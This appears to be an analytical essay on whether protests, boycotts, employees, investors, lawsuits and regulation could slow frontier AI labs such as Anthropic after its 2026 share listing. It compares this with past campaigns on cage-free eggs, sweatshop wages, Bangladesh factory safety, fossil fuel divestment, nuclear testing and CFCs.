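Demonstrations helped boycotts get noticed. After King accounted for the type of company targeted, boycotts accompanied by a march, picket or sit-in attracted about twice as much further coverage as those without one. Boycotts backed by large organisations attracted over ten times as much as those backed by informal groups. But demonstrations had no clear effect on the share price when the boycott began. Kellogg Insight reported a larger effect from another of King's studies, in which protests lowered companies' expected returns by about 1% over 26 days.

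Radical groups can help or hurt moderate ones in the same movement, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Radicals may make the moderates' demands look reasonable, so that a company settles with the moderates, or they may discredit the whole cause and give the company an excuse to ignore everyone. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) distinguishes activists who confront companies from those who cooperate with them, and the two can depend on each other. Suppose a hostile campaign would cost a lab $5 million and a deal with moderates would cost it $2 million. The lab gains from the deal only if it reduces the cost of the campaign by more than $2 million, so it has little reason to settle if the radicals would carry on regardless.

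King's boycott studies cannot settle which effect is more common, because they measure how companies responded to a campaign, not how one group's tactics changed another's chances. The question is equally open for AI. Nolan reported that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed its shares, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of producing more capable AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a pause but wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His position sounds moderate next to the protesters' demand, as a positive flank effect would predict. But he had called for pacing earlier in the autumn, before the protest, so the protest can't have caused it.

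### Recruits and the "race to the top"

Amodei thinks job candidates can spread good practices from one lab to another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, he wrote, the other companies almost always become "much more interested in" the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls the result a race to the top and says it counteracts the commercial pressure to cut corners.

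Recruits can plausibly influence labs because qualified staff are scarce. Anthropic described the competition for them as exceptionally intense in its prospectus and had more than 600 open roles, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. A recruit who chooses one lab over another also hurts the rival immediately, without a public campaign. But Amodei was describing his own company's success, and his account of the recruits names neither the practices nor the rivals that adopted them. His account is much better evidence that recruits influence rival labs than that their influence is strong.

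Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), liked the mechanism but worried that it could send false signals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about X when they joined for another reason. Suppose X was the reason 20 of 100 recruits joined, and half of the other 80 also cite it. Rivals then hear that X persuaded 60 recruits, three times the true number. That mistake is useful if X makes models safer, but if X mostly looks good in an interview, rivals may spend money on it that would have done more elsewhere. Mowshowitz thought the effects were usually good.

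Mowshowitz's larger objection is to the race itself. Amodei admits that a leading lab does more to raise the others' standards but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies accelerating every lab. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works to some extent even for a lab that is behind, which weakens the case for staying in front. The race to the top might lead all the labs to adopt a practice, but it gives job candidates no way to reward a slower race, because anyone who joins Anthropic for its safety work also helps it compete.

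### Staff leverage after Anthropic's flotation

A lab's employees can object in meetings, refuse work, speak to the press or leave. King credits employee activism with starting the spread of benefits for same-sex partners among American companies, though these benefits cost a company far less than falling behind in a race would. Lab employees are hard to replace quickly, and by Mowshowitz's figures Anthropic had about $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee. If several experts left a key team together, they could delay a model more directly than any boycott could.

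But employees' shares give them a reason to stay. On 30 September, holders of Anthropic's stock options had paper gains of $119 billion, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. About $73 billion of that had vested, so they could exercise those options. The remaining $46 billion or so depended mainly on their staying at the company. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held more than $1 million in shares, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reported. Hill's chief executive said that very few people were leaving, because they understood what they would give up. These figures are estimates from a model, and another firm counted only about 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million in vested shares.

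A slowdown that lowered the share price would cost these employees money even if they agreed with it. They could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the annual results. Most then have to schedule further sales in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, so much of their wealth will depend on Anthropic's growth for some time. Amodei has reportedly worried that large rewards could make it harder to keep staff committed to the mission. The Free Press Journal also reports that Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its stock fell to zero.

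Wealth can also make staff more independent. Someone who has already sold $5 million of shares can afford to resign on principle, or to speak out and risk being fired. The stock market listing may weaken staff pressure while most shares are still locked up or unvested, then strengthen it later if staff who care about safety sell their shares and keep their views.

A special class of shares also gives Anthropic's employees a formal vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz found that employees and founders together could overrule the independent trust that helps govern the company, but this gives employees little power to slow Anthropic against the founders' wishes. The workforce grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four in five employees joined after 2024. Several people who know the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep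 its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a letter to AI researchers. He argued that the labs' safety work doesn't slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected each lab's claim that it must get there before a less responsible rival. He invited people to join organisations outside the race, including LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safe AI. When CBS News asked him about newly rich AI researchers in November (*We're racing towards huge dangers*), he said that those who cared about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they were doing.

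Employees who worry about safety have a serious argument for staying at a lab, and Bengio conceded its main premise, that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. If they all leave, the lab can replace them with people who worry less, and nobody remains to object to a rushed launch or notice that a test went badly. Staying also lets an employee influence decisions for years, much longer than the few weeks of attention a resignation attracts.

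The argument depends on what employees do while they stay at a lab. Bengio quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, describing colleagues who had accepted the race and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Such people keep the lab running and put little pressure on it. The movement loses much less when someone who was silent inside a lab leaves and becomes useful elsewhere. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, the independent evaluator, and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every lab to invest too little in safety.

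Departures from one lab also do nothing to slow its rivals. If Anthropic's most worried researchers were the only ones to take Bengio's advice, the lab that cared most about safety would lose them and the others would gain ground. A coordinated walkout across labs would avoid that problem, but Bengio asked each reader to decide individually.

### Investors and lenders

Shareholders can press a company by voting, selling their shares or refusing to provide more money. At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders' votes have little effect. According to the company's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The trust generally elects a majority of the directors. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, but their owners can't outvote the founders, which is why the Los Angeles Times concluded in *Anthropic says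 its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public investors would have no voice in how the company is run.

This structure protects the founders from both campaigners and impatient investors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the public's. If its founders wanted to slow down, the law and the share structure would give them more freedom to do so than most executives have. Activists could still use a shareholder resolution to attract publicity. A resolution to phase out BP's oil and gas production won only 7% of the vote, but Baron noted that it drew considerable public attention.

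Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite being warned about the dangers of AI. Risks took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Investors asked for several times as many shares as were on offer, and Anthropic sold them above its original price range. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so investors may have read the warnings as legal routine.

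Anthropic's spending commitments push it towards growth. Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October, including about $450 billion in cloud contracts over seven to ten years. Anthropic can't cancel most of those contracts. The Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* that Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is running. That is more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026, and over half of its monthly revenue in the third quarter. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, revenue rises and falls with use while many costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave the company short of cash and raise the risk that it defaults on its financing agreements.

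However, Anthropic isn't about to run out of money. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the flotation brought in about $79 billion more. Spread evenly, the cloud contracts cost between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Even without any revenue, Anthropic's reserves would cover these contracts for roughly three to five years, but not its salaries and other commitments as well. It could afford to delay a model by a few months. A long slowdown while rivals kept improving would be much harder, because Anthropic signed the contracts expecting rapid growth. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement central to the business plan and saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus offers embedded evaluators, but it offers a slowdown only if the whole industry takes part.

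### Lawsuits and the threat of regulation

People harmed by a model can sue its developer, and officials can investigate or restrict a lab. Both can be very expensive for the lab. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But courts are slow. The Pentagon dispute became public in February, and Anthropic was still asking for another hearing in late October, after rulings in August and September. By then it had released several new models.

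Amodei wants Congress to keep existing liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz agreed, calling liability vital but insufficient because the incentives do not line up. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a lab worth $1.5 trillion caused $15 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss. After the worst disasters, there might be no working court to sue in.

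The fear of regulation gives labs a reason to care about each other's conduct. The prospectus warned that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring public backlash and sweeping rules for the whole industry, Boston 25 News reported. But this threat rewards caution less than it might seem to, because if the public punishes every lab for one lab's accident, careful labs benefit only to the extent that their own caution makes an accident less likely.

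Governments can also push against safety. Anthropic told investors that its views on AI safety and regulation could bring political backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It might face investigations or selective enforcement, lose government contracts, or have more trouble getting visas for its staff. A less outspoken lab would not face these risks, but Anthropic said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

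## What have campaigns won from competing companies in other industries?

Campaigners have several times persuaded fierce competitors to adopt the same costly practice. Food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, factories that made shoes for Nike raised wages, and clothing brands signed a binding contract on building safety. AI campaigners who hope to repeat these successes need to know how many companies kept their word and how much it cost them.

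### Cage-free eggs, one sector at a time

A hen in a battery cage has less than half a square foot of space. American advocates first tried to change this by law. In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States and the egg producers' trade association agreed to seek a national law requiring larger cages, but Congress refused to pass it. The advocates then turned to the companies that buy eggs.

Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the US cage-free campaigns, describes their method in *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* Most of the major farm animal groups agreed to make a single demand, that companies stop buying eggs from caged hens. They tried to meet each company before a campaign began and show it what they had planned, and many companies gave in at that point. Those that refused faced street protests, advertisements around their headquarters, shareholder resolutions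 and letters from film stars.

The advocates started with food-service companies, then moved on to fast-food chains, manufacturers and grocers. Each pledge put pressure on the company's direct competitors to follow. Early pledges also led egg producers to build some cage-free capacity, which made later pledges easier to fulfill. Activists regard a February 2015 pledge by Sodexo, a catering company, as the catalyst, according to The Washington Post's *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement*. McDonald's, the largest egg buyer in the United States, followed that September, and Walmart and Kroger in 2016. Soon all 25 of the largest American grocers and 16 of the 20 largest fast-food chains had pledged. By 2025 more than 3,400 companies worldwide had done so, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025).

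### How many companies kept the promise

Sarfas (2025), writing for The Humane League, one of the campaign groups, reported in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free pledges due by 2024. When Carley Betts shared the figure on an online forum, a reader objected that it counted pledges, not hens. If nine companies with a million hens each keep their pledges and one with 20 million doesn't, the fulfilment rate is 90%, but only 31% of the hens are out of cages.

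Another 1,116 pledges were due at the end of 2025. In September 2025, companies had fulfilled 16% of them, were reporting progress on 27%, and were reporting nothing on the remaining 58%, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, a review of the evidence on corporate campaigns. Kroger missed its deadline, as Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* recorded. Hershey and Campbell's met their targets, but Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed their policies, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026).

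Companies did least in regions where campaigners were weakest. Unilever buys only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for the cage-free share in Asia and Oceania was 7%, and it has said it will drop its global target. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels complied with its pledge in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. Both examples come from a campaigners' press release, *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026).

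Even so, the cage-free share of hens rose from 10% to 46% in the United States and from 42% to 64% in Europe, Open Philanthropy reported. The American share was about 48% in May 2026, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*.

How much of this the campaigns caused is less clear. Ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, and the European Union has banned the smallest cages since 2012, so Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns against crediting outreach with every rise in pledges. Open Philanthropy was confident that the pledges wouldn't have happened without the advocates, but thought that much or all of the later success might have been inevitable once the first companies signed.

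*The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023) gives the most careful estimate of the effect of companies' cage-free pledges. It covers 44 countries from 2006 to 2018 and controls for cage laws, bird flu and lasting differences between countries. One additional pledge raised the share of a country's hens that were cage-free by 0.035 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). By that estimate, the 16 pledges Canadian companies made in 2017 would have freed nearly 147,000 hens from cages.

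Nearly 500 companies operating in the United States had pledged by 2022. If the international average applied there, their pledges would explain about 17 points of the American increase, or roughly half. This is a loose extrapolation, and Mendez and Peacock cite an earlier model in which pledges accounted for only 2 to 10 points by 2018. They have moderate confidence in their result and disclose that their employer has ties to The Humane League.

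### Wages in Nike's supplier factories

In the 1990s, activists and journalists accused Nike, Reebok and Adidas of profiting from low pay and harsh conditions in the Asian factories that made their shoes. They published exposés and protested at shops, and later in the decade students campaigned at American universities whose teams wore the brands. In 1998 Nike's founder, Phil Knight, conceded in a speech that the company's products had become synonymous with "slave wages" and promised a higher minimum age for workers, cleaner air in factories and outside monitoring.

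The best evidence of what the workers gained comes from Indonesia. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), Harrison and Scorse compared wage growth in foreign-owned and exporting factories in the targeted regions or sectors before and after the campaigns began. The campaigns led to large increases in real wages. They also reduced profits and investment and made smaller factories more likely to close, but had no significant effect on total employment.

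The best-known figure from this research is a 50% rise in real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants, but it reflects both the campaigns and a higher legal minimum wage (Harrison and Scorse, 2004, *Moving Up or Moving Out?*). The higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment across manufacturing, while the campaigns did not reduce it in textiles, footwear and clothing. *Improving the conditions of workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) explains that one reason was growing demand for these goods, which let foreign-owned and exporting firms pay more and still hire.

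Some of the cost of the campaigns therefore fell on suppliers, and activism probably encouraged some plants to leave Indonesia. The brands could keep selling shoes whether or not those plants stayed. The promises were also not always carried out in the factories. Mendez and Peacock's review of other research found that voluntary codes of conduct for suppliers generally have a small positive effect on workers' rights.

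### A binding contract in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers had ordered workers back inside. Many of the factories had passed audits commissioned by Western brands, but those audits didn't cover the building's structure.

Unions and labour groups had already drafted a safety agreement that would take effect once four brands had signed. By the time of the collapse, only the American owner of Calvin Klein and the German retailer Tchibo had done so. The agreement resembled a conditional pause commitment, and it had no effect for about a year because too few competitors joined.

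After the collapse, campaigners set a deadline in mid-May and petitions gathered more than a million signatures. H&M, then the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, agreed to sign, and Inditex, the owner of Zara, and other large competitors followed within days. More than 200 brands eventually joined the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which covered some 1,600 factories and about two million workers. It differed from earlier codes of conduct in several ways:

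- Independent engineers inspected every factory and published the results.
- Brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, by lending money, paying more or by other means.
- Brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, so a dangerous factory couldn't keep its orders by moving from one member to another.
- Unions had half the seats on the governing committee and could take a brand to binding arbitration.

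Two global unions used the last of these terms in 2016 to bring cases against two brands for failing to get their suppliers to make repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million. After five years, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards that inspectors had found, by the Accord's own count. Many repairs were late, and the scheme covered only the dangers that the parties had written into it. Boilers were not among them in 2017, when one exploded at a factory that the Accord had inspected and killed 13 people.

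The Accord's effects are harder to establish than its inspection record, because brands and factories weren't assigned to it at random and Bangladesh raised its minimum wage and changed its labour law in the same year. The closest experimental evidence comes from a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up with weaker obligations to workers. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), the economist Laura Boudreau studied 84 of the Alliance's supplier factories and had the buyers enforce a legal requirement for safety committees in a randomly chosen group of them. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, without measurable harm to wages or to the factories' competitiveness. This suggests that buyers acting together can enforce a rule with little economic harm, but it doesn't show how many lives the Accord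 saved.

Of the successful campaigns, this one came closest to solving a race, because each brand knew that its competitors had accepted the same terms and that outsiders would check compliance. The campaign succeeded only after more than 1,100 people had died, although the text of the agreement had been available beforehand.

### Fossil fuel divestment

The fossil fuel divestment campaign asked universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in coal, oil and gas companies. It was very successful by its own measure, with around 1,600 institutions that hold about $40 trillion in assets making some commitment to divest. The $40 trillion counts everything these institutions own, not just the shares they sold. But the world used more fossil fuel in 2024 than in any earlier year.

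Selling a share doesn't take money from the company that issued it, because another investor buys it. Divestment can affect the company only if enough investors refuse to hold its shares to lower the price. That raises the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors for new money, and some projects are no longer worth funding. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated how much divestment changes the cost of capital. The change depends on how much of the market's money belongs to investors who divest, how large the targeted companies are in the economy, and how easily other shares can replace theirs. With realistic values, it was too small to affect investment decisions. For example, an oil company that expects a new field to return 12% would drill it whether investors require 8% or 8.01%.

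Lenders may have more influence than shareholders, because a company that relies on a few banks can't replace them as easily. The economists Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that coal companies whose banks had adopted strict policies against coal borrowed less and were more likely to close plants. Divestment campaigners say their main aim is to make the industry politically unwelcome, an effect that a study of share prices can't measure.

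Oil companies responded differently from food companies because campaigners wanted different things from them. McDonald's could give up eggs from caged hens and keep selling breakfasts, but an oil company that gave up oil would lose most of its revenue.

### Should AI campaigners copy these tactics?

Some animal advocates think AI safety groups should copy the egg campaigns. They argue that the AI movement has respected researchers and radical protesters but too few professional groups in between to keep pressure on a named company until it meets a specific demand. In the egg campaigns, some organisations helped companies change while others threatened those that refused, and each made the other's work easier.

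Several of the conditions that Animal Charity Evaluators associates with success apply to AI. A few large companies dominate the market, they compete partly on reputation, and some profess values that campaigners can hold them to. But campaigns do worse when a product is strategically important to the state, when the demand is complex, and when outsiders can't easily check the result, all of which apply to AI. Inspectors have no way to check whether a lab has slowed its research that is comparable to looking for cages in a barn.

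Food chains, Nike and the Accord's brands were all buyers, so they could impose a standard on their suppliers and leave them with much of the work. A frontier lab makes its own product and would have to bear any delay itself. The nearest equivalent to McDonald's in the AI industry is a bank or software company that buys access to models. If large business customers refused to buy from any lab that did not admit independent evaluators, each customer would give up little and no lab would gain by keeping evaluators out. But these customers want better models too, so they could more plausibly demand inspections than a slowdown.

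Former campaigners say a company gives in when it expects the campaign to cost more than the concession. They disagree about what this means for AI. The pessimists point out that a food company can work out the cost of better eggs in advance, whereas a lab that falls behind might lose almost everything. The optimists reply that a close race also makes disruption more damaging, because a lab could fall behind if its managers and researchers are distracted.

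Both are right, but the optimists' point helps only with small demands. If a campaign would delay a lab by two weeks, the lab would do better to accept a demand that delays it by one week, such as a longer outside test, but not one that delays it by six months. That remains true whether a week's lead is worth $10 million or $10 billion, because a higher value makes both delays more expensive by the same proportion. To win a six-month pause from a single lab in this way, campaigners would have to delay it by six months or threaten something else it valued as much.

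### Vague promises

Companies promise to care about animal welfare much more readily than they promise to meet a specific standard by a fixed date. A vague promise brings the same publicity and gives campaigners nothing to check. Some companies have gone from measurable pledges back to vague ones. Kraft Heinz once promised to buy only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. According to LiveNews.co.nz, under its September 2026 policy the company keeps that commitment for North America and Europe, but elsewhere will only "continue to monitor the availability and affordability" of such eggs. Radisson said it would focus on implementation instead of setting more deadlines that it saw no clear way to meet.

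AI labs have even more room to be vague, since there is no agreed equivalent of "cage-free". A lab could promise to develop AI responsibly, or to slow down if the risks became too great, without saying who would judge. A measurable promise would name the models it covers, the test, who runs it, when the results are published and what the lab must do if a model fails. Campaigners can't demand this until someone has written the standard, and by then the technology may have changed.

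Animal advocates asked companies for healthier breeds of chicken before researchers had established which breeds were best. They got companies to promise to use whichever breeds an independent certifier approved once the research was finished. A lab could likewise promise to run any test that a trusted outside body approved and to publish the results. The promise would specify who decides, even though the details of the tests were still open. Campaigners would need a certifier that neither the labs nor their critics could control, and the certifier would need tests that could keep up with the models.

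### What each concession costs

Barter (2025), writing for The Humane League, estimated that cage-free eggs cost 19 cents a dozen more to produce. A chain that bought two billion eggs a year would pay about $32 million more if its suppliers passed on exactly that increase. Producers may not recover all of the added cost. In an industry-funded study, Caputo (2023) estimated that egg producers' profits would fall by $72.5 million a year if the cage-free share rose by 20 points, cage-free eggs cost 20% more to produce and demand stayed the same.

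Nobody knows how much a delay would cost a lab. As a rough example, if falling three months behind its rivals took 5% off the value of a $1 trillion lab, shareholders would lose $50 billion, about 1,500 times the food chain's annual bill. Anthropic was worth roughly $1 trillion soon after it went public. A boycott with the average effect found in King's study would cost the same shareholders less than $5 billion.

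| Concession | Cost to those who make it | What a competitor gains by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs | About 19 cents a dozen | A slightly cheaper ingredient |
| Higher wages at Indonesian suppliers | Lower profits and investment, and some closures | Cheaper labour, possibly in another country |
| The Bangladesh Accord | Fees of up to $500,000 a year for each brand, plus help with repairs | Somewhat cheaper clothes, at the risk of another scandal |
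| Giving up oil and gas | Most of the company's revenue | The customers it leaves behind |
| A three-month delay to a frontier model | $50 billion in the example above | Customers, staff and perhaps a lasting lead |

The figure for a lab assumes that its rivals keep going. If all the labs waited three months together, each would mainly lose the revenue that better models would have brought in during that time. The food companies could agree to change one at a time because none of them lost much by going first. To win a slowdown, campaigners would have to bring most of the competitors into one agreement with inspections and penalties, as the unions did in Bangladesh.

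## Has public opposition slowed an arms race or a technology race?

Public opposition has helped slow some arms and technology races, but usually only partly. The nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in the open air but kept testing them underground. European supermarkets stopped selling genetically modified food, but American farmers planted more genetically modified crops. These cases resemble the AI race more than the campaigns against food and clothing companies do, because anyone who stopped risked giving a rival a military or commercial lead.

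### The nuclear test ban

In the 1950s, the nuclear powers tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and radioactive fallout drifted far beyond the test sites. In 1957, the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. In its first newspaper advertisement, 48 prominent Americans demanded that every country stop testing immediately. They saw a test ban as a first step towards controlling the weapons themselves.

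In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would halt its nuclear tests if nobody else tested, much like a conditional pause commitment. That summer, an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a ban, and President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then carried out no full-scale tests for nearly three years (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Looking Back*, calls public concern about testing a key factor behind this moratorium.

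No treaty required countries to observe the moratorium. France had not joined it and tested its first bomb in February 1960. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, members of Congress and the military pressed President Kennedy to respond. The United States resumed its own tests within weeks, and in 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

Talks on a permanent nuclear test ban stalled over inspections. Underground explosions are harder to detect from a distance, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the Soviet Union. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections, Kennedy wanted more, and by July 1963 Khrushchev had ruled out even one, saying it would help spies. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out, which removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. They then finished in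 under two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's explosions without sending inspectors.

It is hard to separate the movement's influence from that of the Cuban missile crisis, which had brought the two governments close to nuclear war in October 1962. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and proposed the June 1963 speech in which Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as no other country did. But Kennedy used Cousins as a messenger because he already wanted a treaty, so this was closer to diplomacy than to pressure. Public opinion had a clearer effect that autumn, when Kennedy needed popular support to get the treaty through the Senate, which approved it by 80 votes to 19.

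Kennedy also needed the military's support, which he won by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Underground testing continued for three more decades, while France tested above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did greatly reduce the fallout that had made testing so unpopular, and the movement then shrank. In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner adds that some activists were exhausted and others had turned to opposing the Vietnam War. Governments did not conclude a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996.

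### The nuclear freeze and Ronald Reagan

The next large American movement demanded much more. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, and several peace groups published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". According to *The SDI*, a study of the movement, they wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That made it hard for opponents to accuse them of wanting America to disarm alone.

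The proposed nuclear freeze was very popular. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner reports that nearly a million people joined a demonstration in New York in June 1982. Freeze proposals were on the ballot in ten states that autumn and won in nine. Including local ballots, about a third of the American electorate had a chance to vote on the freeze. In polls the following year, an average of 72% of Americans supported it and 20% opposed it.

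President Reagan never agreed to a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting one in May 1983, but Cortright (2022) writes in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* that it did nothing to restrain the build-up. The Senate rejected a similar resolution. The administration then stationed new missiles in Western Europe, and in 1984 Reagan easily beat a candidate who had endorsed the freeze. Campaigners had more success with a narrower demand. Their parallel campaign against the MX, a new long-range missile, helped to reduce the planned number from 200 to 50.

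Historians disagree about whether the movement also pushed Reagan towards arms control. Wittner's evidence comes partly from Reagan's officials. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many of them saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". In April 1982, shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

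Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. Military spending kept rising, and the movement had lost its influence by Reagan's second term, when the superpowers reached their agreements. Reagan had also belonged to a group that favoured abolishing atomic weapons as early as 1945. In Peterson's account, the White House treated the freeze as an electoral problem and tried to split the movement by appealing to its religious supporters on abortion and school prayer.

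Others credit the military build-up. George Bush, Reagan's successor, claimed in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked and that the administration had ignored the freeze campaigners. Wittner replied in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that former Soviet leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, denied that American military power had intimidated them.

There is good evidence that the movement changed what Reagan said. The evidence that it produced the treaties is weaker, because they came only after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. But Gorbachev often met Western campaigners, and Wittner argues that he followed their advice when he halted Soviet tests and agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. If so, the campaigners influenced a rival government whose own citizens had much less freedom to protest. Gorbachev also accepted the inspections that Khrushchev had refused. Under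 the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, each side sent inspectors to the other's bases.

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protest made Reagan's shift towards a freeze 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, and the treaties that followed 5 to 15 points more likely. These are educated guesses based on only a few hours' work on each case, and Harrison has himself taken part in AI protests.

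### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Molina and Rowland called for a boycott and ban of CFC sprays. American sales of spray cans fell, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Manufacturers could switch to substitutes such as butane, as Time reported, so the ban cost them little.

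Other countries kept using CFC sprays. World production dipped after the American ban but was climbing again by the early 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. In 1985 the world made 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs, about 30% of them in the United States, so more than two-thirds of production would have continued even if every American producer had stopped.

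Producers elsewhere began to cut back only after governments agreed on international limits. In 1985 researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required members to freeze CFC production and then cut it by 50% by 1999 (Los Angeles Times, *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*). Members also had to report their production and trade and stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would therefore lose many of its customers.

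The American company DuPont, which made 20% to 25% of the world's CFCs, gradually changed its position on regulating them. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to its own position statement, it wanted further regulation to wait for more research. Montague reported in *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* that the company had come to support worldwide production limits. But in early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, still refused to stop making CFCs.

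Three weeks later DuPont announced that it would stop making ozone-destroying chemicals. An international team of scientists had just found that ozone levels over some populated areas of the United States and Europe had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969. Company officials said the finding had changed their position, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, and the timing supports their account.

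Greenpeace's *Du Pont* gives a less flattering explanation, that the company wanted to dominate the market for replacements. Both explanations could be true. New evidence made a ban more likely, and a company that expects a ban can profit by having a substitute ready. International limits would also stop its competitors from undercutting it with the old product.

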